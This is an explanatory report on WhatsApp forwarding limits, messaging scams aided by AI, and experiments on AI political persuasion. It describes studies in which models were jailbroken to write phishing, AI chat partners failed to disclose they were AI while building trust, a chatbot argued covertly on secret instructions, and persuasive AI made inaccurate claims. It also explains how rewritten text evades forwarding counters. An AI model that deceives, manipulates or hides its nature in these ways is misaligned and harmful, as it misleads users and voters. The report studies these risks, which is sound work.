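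Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, gave another example to Poynter (2019). Early in 2019, Brazil's education minister, Abraham Weintraub, claimed that university campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. Within 24 hours, circulation of old, out-of-context pictures of nude students on WhatsApp had risen by 950%, even though the forwarding limit of five was in force.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same simulation. Chen reported that the change was working but that WhatsApp could do more, while Poynter reported that it had been less effective against viral hoaxes than users might have thought. Both conclusions are defensible because they differ on how much a delay helps. When WhatsApp tightened the rule in 2020, MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) explained that the idea was to give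 truth a chance to catch up with falsehood. That works only if someone uses the extra time. Melo and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp use it to temporarily disable forwarding for suspect content and users, particularly during elections. Melo's thesis goes further and sketches how the app could, without breaking encryption, help users recognise items that fact-checkers have already debunked.

The sample consists of public political groups, which are unusually well connected and full of people who want messages to spread. Melo and colleagues argue that it gives a lower bound on how far messages can travel, because the groups are only part of the network. That holds for the number of people reached, but ordinary networks of families and colleagues would probably pass on a political rumour less eagerly, and a cap might have more effect there.

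### WhatsApp's own figures

The first of two figures WhatsApp has published is a 25% fall in forwarded messages. A spokesperson told the Press Trust of India that the fall happened during the 2018 trial, according to Swarajya, an Indian magazine. It therefore came mostly from a cap of 20, with a cap of five only in India, and doesn't measure the effect of the later worldwide cap of five. Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) repeats the figure and describes it as a global decrease in all forwards.

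Highly forwarded messages fell 70% within about two weeks of WhatsApp's one-chat limit of April 2020, according to a company statement reported in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

Both falls are large, and making forwarding harder very likely reduced it. But the figures count messages whether or not they are false, and most forwards are harmless. Meta listed funny videos, reflections and prayers among the things people forward, and only about a fifth of the viral items in the Indian study were false. If the limits deterred casual users who pass on greetings more than activists who pass on propaganda, the share of remaining forwards that were false could have risen. Nobody outside the company can tell, because it did not publish the underlying counts or any breakdown by type of content.

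The timing makes the 70% figure especially hard to interpret. Meta reported a significant increase in forwarding in the weeks before the change, as people reacted to the pandemic, and some of that surge would probably have subsided anyway. A comparison with users who did not yet have the limit would have separated its effect from that decline, but Meta did not publish one.

WhatsApp had a better opportunity to measure the effect of its limits in 2018, when for six months it capped forwards at five chats in India and 20 elsewhere. It could have compared the change in India with the change in other countries. WhatsApp wrote in January 2019 that it had carefully evaluated the test, but it published only a single global percentage. Benevenuto complained to Poynter that no one knew whether WhatsApp had tested the number five before choosing it, or how well it worked. WhatsApp had tried it in India,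 but he was right that the public didn't know how effective it was.

WhatsApp's forwarding counter can also miss a message that is still spreading. A fall in the number of messages labelled as highly forwarded could therefore mean that fewer people shared them, or that more people shared them in ways that left the counter at zero.

### Ways around the counter

Brazilian data show that people get around WhatsApp's forwarding limits. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups for political discussion. They compared copies of the same media files and found that, when WhatsApp had marked a file as forwarded many times, 59% of its duplicates lacked the mark. They concluded that users can easily share media beyond the limits.

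The counter tracks each copy of a message separately, so a viral file can lack the flag for two reasons. Someone may deliberately break the chain by saving the file and uploading it again, which restarts the count at zero. Or several people may forward the same message, and because each branch keeps its own count, the file can appear in hundreds of groups through short branches that never reach five forwards. Melo's thesis includes diagrams of both cases. Only the first is evasion, and the 59% figure does not distinguish between them.

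This is the strongest measured evidence on the limits, because it comes from real messages and needs no assumptions about how rumours behave. But it covers only public political groups, where people have the most reason to get around a rule. It also does not show that the limits are useless, since many people won't save a file and upload it again. That extra work is small, though, and won't deter someone who runs a campaign.

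### What readers make of the labels

The double arrow could help even where the cap does not, if it made readers more sceptical. But WhatsApp presented its labels mainly as information about where a message came from, rather than as a reason to doubt it. Daniels wrote that the original "forwarded" label was there to show that the sender had not written the message, and Meta described the double arrow as a sign that a message did not come from a close contact.

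People in the UK interpret the labels in many different ways. Hall, Lawson and colleagues found this when they interviewed people about the warnings they see in personal messaging apps for *Beyond Quick Fixes*, a 2023 report from Loughborough University's Everyday Misinformation Project. The university's summary calls for platforms to make the link between forwarding and misinformation more explicit, which they could do without weakening encryption. Interviews can't show how common each interpretation is. The project followed them with a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people, and Loughborough University's *Misinformation on Personal Messaging* (2024) says the survey confirmed and expanded the interview findings across the UK public.

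WhatsApp puts the same double arrow on hoaxes, hymns and genuine flood warnings once they have been forwarded many times. A reader could reasonably take the "forwarded many times" label to mean that many people found a message worth sharing. WABetaInfo reminded its readers that frequent forwarding doesn't confirm a message is real.

WhatsApp also tested a magnifying-glass icon beside highly forwarded messages, which opens a web search for the text. This is closer to what the Loughborough researchers recommend, because it gives readers a way to check a message they doubt. It only helps readers who already have some doubt, though, and people almost never challenged a false message in the Indian, Indonesian and Colombian chats that Garimella and colleagues studied.

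None of these studies tested whether the labels change what people believe or forward. WhatsApp could find out by showing the double arrow to some users and hiding it from others, and no other company could run that experiment inside the app.

### What an agent changes

There seems to be no study of AI agents and forwarding limits, so the following is inference from how the limits work.

The cap works mainly by making mass forwarding tedious. To send an ordinary message to 50 groups, a person has to forward it ten times, five chats at a time. If the message has already been forwarded many times, they have to forward it 50 times, one chat at a time. Most people give up or never start. An AI agent could work through the whole list of groups after a single request, and the cap would add only a little time. WhatsApp may separately detect the behaviour and ban the account.

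An agent can also avoid forwarding by writing the same claim anew for each group. Every version starts with a score of zero, so no label appears and neither the one-group nor the one-chat limit applies. The Brazilian duplicates show that people already reset the score by hand with pictures and videos. Language models make this easy for text, and they can change the wording each time at almost no cost.

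An assistant could remove the forwarding label without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose someone receives an alarming message with a double arrow and asks an assistant to let the family know. The assistant drafts a short note in the user's style, and the user approves it. The relatives then see a personal message from someone they trust, with no sign that the claim had already passed through at least five forwards. An assistant could mention in its draft that the claim came from a viral forward, but the company that designs it decides whether it does.

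The limits would still apply when people forward the agent's message. The first forward starts the counter, and from the second forward the message can go to only one group at a time. An agent therefore affects how many chats a message starts in more than how fast it spreads from each one. Under the assumptions that gave 26 groups above, a message that starts in 100 separate groups would reach up to 2,600 groups before any copy showed the double arrow.

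Bulk senders found this gap long before AI agents did. After Brazil's 2018 election, according to Poynter, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported that companies favouring the winner, Jair Bolsonaro, had spent millions on mass WhatsApp messages against his opponent. Sending a message directly to a long list of phone numbers doesn't require the forward button either. Agents could make such campaigns cheaper and give each recipient a different text, but the forwarding limits have always had this weakness.

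The limits don't touch a false answer that an assistant gives its own user, unless that person passes it on.

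## How do scams in messaging apps work, and what does AI change?

Forwarding limits don't stop scams, because scammers write to each target directly. The scams that take the most money depend on weeks of conversation, and AI can now write much of it. Criminal groups use chatbots every day to translate, polish and draft messages, though a person still sends the messages in most documented scams. In one small trial, an AI earned more trust in a week of WhatsApp messages than human partners did. Nobody has worked out how much money people lose to scams because of AI.

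### From the first message to the last payment

The most expensive scam of this kind joins a false relationship to a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", but Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, prefer "romance-baiting" because the common name dehumanises the victims. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations. Of those workers, 115 held low-level jobs, and most of them had survived human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, smugglers and money launderers. Their accounts, together with the complaints behind the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), give the usual course of the scam:

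1. **First contact.** Workers write to large numbers of strangers by text, on social media or in dating apps, often pretending to have the wrong number. They ask about work, family and savings, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious.
2. **The move to a private chat.** The worker soon suggests an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. The dating site or social network can then no longer see the conversation.
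3. **Trust.** For weeks or months the worker sends friendly or romantic messages every day, in the character of someone attractive and self-made. Investments come up gradually, as something the character happens to be good at.
4. **Payment.** A senior specialist takes over and brings the target onto a fake trading platform, usually for cryptocurrency. The platform displays invented profits and often pays out a small withdrawal, which encourages the target to put in more.
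5. **Repeat demands.** When the victim tries to take the money out, the platform asks for taxes or fees first. After the scammers disappear, someone else may offer to recover the money, for a further fee.

In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, the last stage, with losses of $1.4 billion, although that total includes some money victims lost in the original scam.

Instead of faking a romance, some scammers set up WhatsApp groups of supposedly successful investors who share glowing testimonials (US Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). Police in Singapore counted 48 such cases in about a month, with losses of at least S$3.6 million, or S$75,000 per case on average (Diviyadhaarshini, 2026). Those victims had seen an advertisement for free investing lessons and accepted an invitation to the group. A rule against unsolicited messages would miss many of these scams because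 the victims showed interest first.

### Where the labour goes

Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, using floor plans sketched by trafficking survivors and staffing data confirmed by its personnel office. About 87% of the staff, some 260 people, only found targets and built trust. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. By contrast, one survivor had heard that a copy of a fake trading website, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

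The Associated Press' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is roughly 1,700 a day, so most can have received little more than an opening message.

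*A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, found scam centres in Colombian prisons, in flats and villas, and in offices that pass for ordinary call centres. It attributes their spread to low barriers to entry, since a scam needs little more than a worker, an internet connection and a willingness to deceive. Would-be scammers can buy scripts, contact lists and software from other criminals.

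AI that can chat probably matters more to a small group of scammers working from a flat than to a guarded compound, which already has captive workers to message targets. The number of targets a small group's members can talk to at once limits how much they can steal.

### How much people lose

Official figures are based on victims' reports. The FBI's come from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and the FTC's come from consumers' fraud reports. Losses reported to the FTC reached a record $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Singapore's full-year figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and its early 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026).

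| Figure | Period | Cases or reports | Reported losses | Change in losses from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime | 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| FBI, cryptocurrency investment fraud | 2025 | 61,559 | $7.2 billion | +25% |
| FTC, all fraud | 2025 | 3 million | $15.9 billion | A record, size of rise not given |
| FTC, fraud that began on social media | 2025 | Not given | $2.1 billion | About +10% |
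| Singapore, all scams | 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million | −17.9% |
| Singapore, all scams | January to June 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million | −17.9% |

The FBI and FTC totals overlap, because one victim can report to both, so they should not be added together.

Scams that involve long conversations, such as investment scams, tend to have larger losses. Americans who complained to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud lost about $117,000 on average, and people aged 60 or over reported $2.8 billion of the total losses. In Singapore, the police recorded 5,462 investment scams in 2025, with an average loss of about S$61,600. They recorded more e-commerce scams (6,703), but the average loss was about S$2,500.

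It is harder to say how much of this happens in messaging apps. Americans reported text messages to the FTC more often than any other contact method in 2025, but only 7% of the people who reported losing money were first contacted by text. Websites and apps accounted for 31% of reports with a loss, social media for 28%, phone calls for 11% and email for 10%.

In FTC data, which count WhatsApp as social media, people reported losing more money to scams that began on Facebook than on any other social platform, with WhatsApp a distant second and Instagram third. But the FTC records where a scam started. If someone meets a fake adviser through a Facebook advertisement and then talks to them on WhatsApp for two months, the FTC attributes the loss to Facebook. The figures are therefore a poor guide to where the persuasion takes place, and probably understate the role of messaging apps considerably.

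In Singapore, scammers first contacted victims on messaging platforms in 27.6% of scam cases in the first half of 2026, and on social media in 26.7%, according to police figures in Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026). In 2025, cases on WhatsApp and Telegram fell markedly, while cases on TikTok rose by 37.8%, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

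Estimates of total losses are far higher than reported losses, because most victims never file an official complaint. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated losses for 2024 at nearly $200 billion, according to the Associated Press, about twelve times the $16.6 billion that people reported to the FBI that year. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate, which is probably higher for people who lose their savings than for people who lose $30.

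The other common way to estimate losses is to ask a sample of people what they lost and scale the result up to the whole population. This avoids the reporting problem but makes the estimate sensitive to a few respondents. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims a loss of $100,000 adds $100 to the average, which adds $5 billion to the estimate for a country with 50 million adults.

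Amerhauser and Goodwin cite an estimate that scams and fraud generated more than $1 trillion in 2024, almost 1% of global economic output, and a survey in which 57% of adults said they had experienced a scam in 2025. The $1 trillion figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude. It covers every kind of fraud, and the share from messaging scams is unknown.

### What criminals use AI for

In interviews from late 2024 onward, Gressel and colleagues asked insiders about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

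At least three quarters of the 34 people described using AI for language tasks, such as translating messages, rewriting rough drafts in the voice of their character, and suggesting replies based on the conversation so far. Face-swapping software for short video calls was just as routine. Fewer than 35% described anything closer to automation, such as generating many versions of an opening message or having one worker answer several victims at once with AI drafts. An AI specialist at one syndicate said of language models, "It saves us time and makes our scripts more convincing."

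Specialised software now combines these functions. The Associated Press and the security nonprofit C4ADS identified two suites that scammers in Southeast Asia use (*Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, 2026). Both relied mostly on ChatGPT, but also used Google's Gemini and other models. The software works across dozens of languages, generates automatic replies, helps to develop characters and tracks each employee's performance. It also has legitimate uses. The company TRM Labs analysed cryptocurrency payments and found that scammers who bought the software took in tens of millions of dollars, though they might have made much of that without it.

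OpenAI has published several accounts of scam groups it has banned. The most detailed recent one, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026), describes a network probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the initial lead. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams at the same time, and its members also posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and to make pictures of forged passports and fake trading screens.

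Members of the Poipet network also used the same ChatGPT accounts to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI thinks the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Members mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses.

AI helps scammers most clearly by letting them write in more languages. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes a group, probably in Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. It produced its recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. Very few criminal groups could have hired fluent writers in all six. Amerhauser and Goodwin list instant translation, cloned voices, copied apps and forged documents among the ways AI extends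 scammers' reach.

OpenAI has seen less sign of criminals rebuilding their business around AI. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the groups it banned were repeatedly adding AI to the way they already worked. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an exception, a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. The network used both an automated chatbot and messages that people generated by prompting AI by hand, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

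These cases come from companies and journalists, who can report only what they find. OpenAI, for example, can describe only the misuse of its own models that it detects. The accounts are good evidence of how criminals use AI, but not of how often.

### Why people still do the typing

Gressel and colleagues heard no reports of AI running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message.

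This is plausible given Meta's estimate that AI-written replies in Brazil cost 2 to 9 US cents each. At that price, 1,000 replies in a shift would cost $20 to $90, which may well exceed what a compound spends per shift on a worker it holds by force. Criminals may pay less for AI than ordinary businesses do, and the interviews ended in 2025, so AI could already be cheaper than forced labor.

Every insider who discussed the payment stage said that senior staff handled it. This stage is short, a mistake can waste weeks of preparation, and someone has to judge how a hesitant victim is feeling. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling payments even if AI takes over the earlier stages. They also expect police raids to push syndicates towards automation, because software doesn't require a building where workers are held captive.

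Others expect full automation sooner. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that things were moving towards a world where "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore" (*US tech powers global scam industry*, 2026). His forecast goes beyond what the investigation itself found, which was people working under guard and using AI tools.

### Can an AI win trust as well as a person?

The best direct comparison is an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was asked to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. The human partners had six hours of training. Both the human and AI partners followed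 a week-long plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers allowed only platonic conversation.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the one the AI recommended and four (18%) the one the human recommended. The volunteers also rated the AI higher on overall trust (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance) and emotional trust. Its lead on reliability was not statistically significant. They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which one volunteer called "a very good listener".

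Only six more people installed the AI's app than the human's. Even if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a standard test for paired answers would give a p-value of about 0.03, and less overlap would make it higher. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some of the difference may come from what people wanted on their phones. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out.

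Two features of the experiment make it hard to generalize the result to real scams. First, the human partners were not scammers, who have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their partners were probably less effective than a syndicate's workers. Second, the volunteers had agreed to talk and risked nothing by installing a free app. A real scammer has to get a stranger to reply and later persuade them to hand over money, and the experiment tested neither step.

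The trial does show that an AI from early 2025 could pass for a person through a week of daily messages with educated adults, and that those adults liked the AI. Some volunteers had moments of doubt, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. The models' built-in safeguards should have made them disclose that they were AI, but failed for every major provider the team tested. Three widely used content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. That isn't surprising, since one person taking a kind interest in another looks harmless until the request for money.

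Research on phishing, where a message tries to get someone to click a malicious link, is less informative about long scams but has larger samples. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from two Californian groups. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link in at least one email. The link led to a page explaining the study, so nobody lost money.

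Heiding and Lermen included no emails written by people, so we can't conclude from the 11% that AI is better at this than a human fraudster. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and may have been more careful than usual. The pair also gave six leading models 40 requests each for scam messages aimed at older people. GPT-5 and Claude were the least willing to help. The other four each complied with at least one type of request 70% of the time or more.

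An earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), did compare AI with human experts. Personalised emails written entirely by AI drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by the experts, while generic emails drew 12%. The AI emails needed no expert's time for each message, which matters more than a higher click rate to someone who wants to send thousands.

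No 2026 trial seems to have repeated the WhatsApp experiment with newer models or a larger group. The experiment used models that are now several generations old, so its results probably understate how well AI can hold such a conversation today. How much more money scammers would take as a result is unknown.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

In 2025, the FBI began recording whether complaints involved AI. It received 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, and romance scams for only $19 million.

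The true share of scams that involve AI is almost certainly larger than the reported share. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a well-translated message gives them no reason to suspect it. The FBI's figure for romance scams is about 2% of losses, which is hard to reconcile with all 34 insiders using ChatGPT every day. The FBI also thinks many victims of investment scams do not realise that AI may have been involved.

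But AI's involvement in a scam doesn't mean that it caused the loss. If a scam worker uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a message that would have succeeded anyway, AI has added nothing to the loss. The FBI's category may also include cases where AI was only the bait, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading" program. So $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the money that people lost because of AI.

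National loss totals don't show how much AI helps scammers. Scammers abroad can use the same AI tools to message people in Singapore and the United States, yet reported losses fell in Singapore and rose in the United States in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits enforcement and measures that block scammers from reaching people. Whether or not that is the full explanation, something in Singapore outweighed any boost AI gave scammers.

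The evidence indicates that AI has made scammers more fluent, let them work in more languages, and very likely cut the labour each conversation takes. Nobody has measured how many more people have lost money as a result.

### Which route scammers use

Of the four routes into a chat, scammers depend on accounts that appear to belong to ordinary people. In most documented cases the AI is outside the chat, and insiders described copying text between ChatGPT and the conversation. The clearest known case of an undisclosed agent in a scam is the Indonesian dating agency, which used an automated chatbot.

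None of these investigations describes a scam run through Meta AI, Muse or another company's approved assistant. The business interface's registration and template rules would make it a poor tool for romance scammers.

Scammers who use a commercial chatbot expose their activity to the company that runs it. WhatsApp cannot read their conversations with victims, but OpenAI can read what they type into ChatGPT. In the Poipet case, WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity, and OpenAI found the personas, the forged documents and the staff debts. OpenAI would find nothing if a group ran a downloadable model on its own computers.

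## Can a chat agent change political views, and does it matter that it writes first?

A chat agent can shift the political views of someone who talks with it for about ten minutes, and in experiments AI does this better than champion debaters. Most of the shift fades within months. Writing first lets an agent approach people who never asked to hear from it, but few of them answer. When a political group's AI texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters in 2026, about one in a hundred replied.

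### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the experiments share a basic design:

1. Each participant rates how strongly they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal, often from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns participants at random either to a conversation meant to persuade them or to a control conversation, usually with an AI about something unrelated to politics.
3. Everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups' average ratings.
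4. Some teams ask again weeks or months later, to see how much of the effect remains.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so anything else that might change people's answers, such as that day's news, affects both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

Researchers report the effects in percentage points, which can mean two things. On a 0-to-100 scale, a ten-point effect means the average rating rose by ten, which can happen without anyone switching sides. When researchers count supporters instead, it means ten more people in every hundred back the proposal.

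### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with an AI or a person, without being told which. In the first three, they discussed one of ten UK policy proposals, typically for about 14 minutes.

The human persuaders were skilled and well prepared. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

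| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on a 0–100 scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment only, where the AI did slightly better. By the same measure, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap by about a third.

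The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It answered within a second, in 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

That result matters for messaging apps, where long paragraphs look out of place. Convos, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, has its bots introduce themselves in a sentence and ask a question, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. At that length an agent would probably be about as persuasive as a champion debater rather than more so, but it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

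In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a chat about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore need to hold its conversations shortly before a vote.

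Voters' choice of candidate seems harder to move than their views on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, researchers had AI models argue for leading candidates in recent US, Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is still a larger shift than a typical video advertisement produces.

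### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which is one reason to worry more about agents that reply than about bulk messages.

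The AI persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to argue with information were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the AI personal details about the reader added less than half a point to the effect. Garimella found so few AI-made items in Indian chats that he suggested AI might matter more for tailoring messages to individuals. On this evidence, tailoring adds little, at least for views on policy.

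The most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the combination of model, training and instructions that the team estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since a model told to make up facts produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Models seem to get more facts wrong when they try to produce many of them quickly.

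Readers are poor at spotting false claims. In the contest with debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

More groups are also gaining control over these systems. The 2025 team trained a model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, then applied it to drafts from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A group running such a system on its own computers would not have to get past a company's safeguards.

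In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Chatting with an AI raised the share who signed by up to 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and arguing with information worked worst of the eight strategies tested. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition, so political texting may do more to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

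### An assistant that waits for an opening

All these participants were paid to discuss a subject that a researcher chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then split them at random into three groups for eight weeks. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second had a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at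 the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

The covert version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a subject that connects easily to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw an argument. When the subject came up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

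The rarity of arguments doesn't explain the whole gap. On the study's broader three-question measure, the covert version had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated that it had about a fifth of the effect among people who received an argument.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The open conversation's effect was measured immediately, while a covert argument might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was about two fifths of the open conversation's. That subgroup was not randomly chosen, so the estimate is rough, but the tenfold difference in the headline result probably overstates how much weaker a covert argument is when someone reads it.

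The margin of error for the 1-point figure runs from a 1.6-point shift in the wrong direction to a 3.7-point shift in the intended one. The three-question measure gives clearer evidence that the effect was above zero.

People given the covert version were also somewhat more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably change more users' views but also lose more customers.

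### An agent that texts strangers

An assistant already has its user's attention but must wait for the right subject to come up. A campaign can choose the subject of the texts it sends, but people can ignore them.

Several American companies sold AI texting to campaigns for the 2026 elections. One of them, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, wanted more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that target by July, according to NPR. A Republican strategist said that a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone replies. Recipients may not be able to tell that the agent didn't write first.

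The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it identified as undecided. The message introduced a "virtual assistant" and invited questions. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 people responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the texts contributed.

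Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another vendor, gave NPR higher figures. He said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. The response rates and the number of conversations are consistent if he counted only the longer exchanges as conversations.

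Vendors benefit from high numbers, and none of these figures comes from a trial. The field trials of political texting that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite measured whether texts got people to vote, not whether they changed opinions.

Reply rates may also fall. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that voters have tuned out political texts as they have become more numerous, and that Apple now lets iPhone users filter solicitations out of their main inbox. A co-founder of Convos told the magazine that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI, but he called the evidence anecdotal.

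*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examined how people feel about being contacted by a political campaign. Participants in the US and UK imagined that either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them. As the title suggests, the researchers were looking for a penalty to campaigns for using AI. Because participants only imagined the contact, the experiment can't show how many people would reply to a real message.

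### Multiplying reach by effect

The number of people an agent wins over is

texts sent × share who reply × share of those who stay to talk × effect of the conversation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on college fees for undocumented immigrants. A chat with an AI raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. The AI itself cost about five cents per conversation.

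The table applies those numbers to a million texts, using an invented price of two cents to send each one. It also includes the 21-point immediate effect from the 2026 field experiment as a generous upper case.

| Replies | Stay to talk | Conversations | Supporters gained, lasting effect (5 points) | Supporters gained, immediate effect (21 points) | Cost per lasting supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
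| 10% (vendor's high figure) | 20% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 4,200 | $21 |
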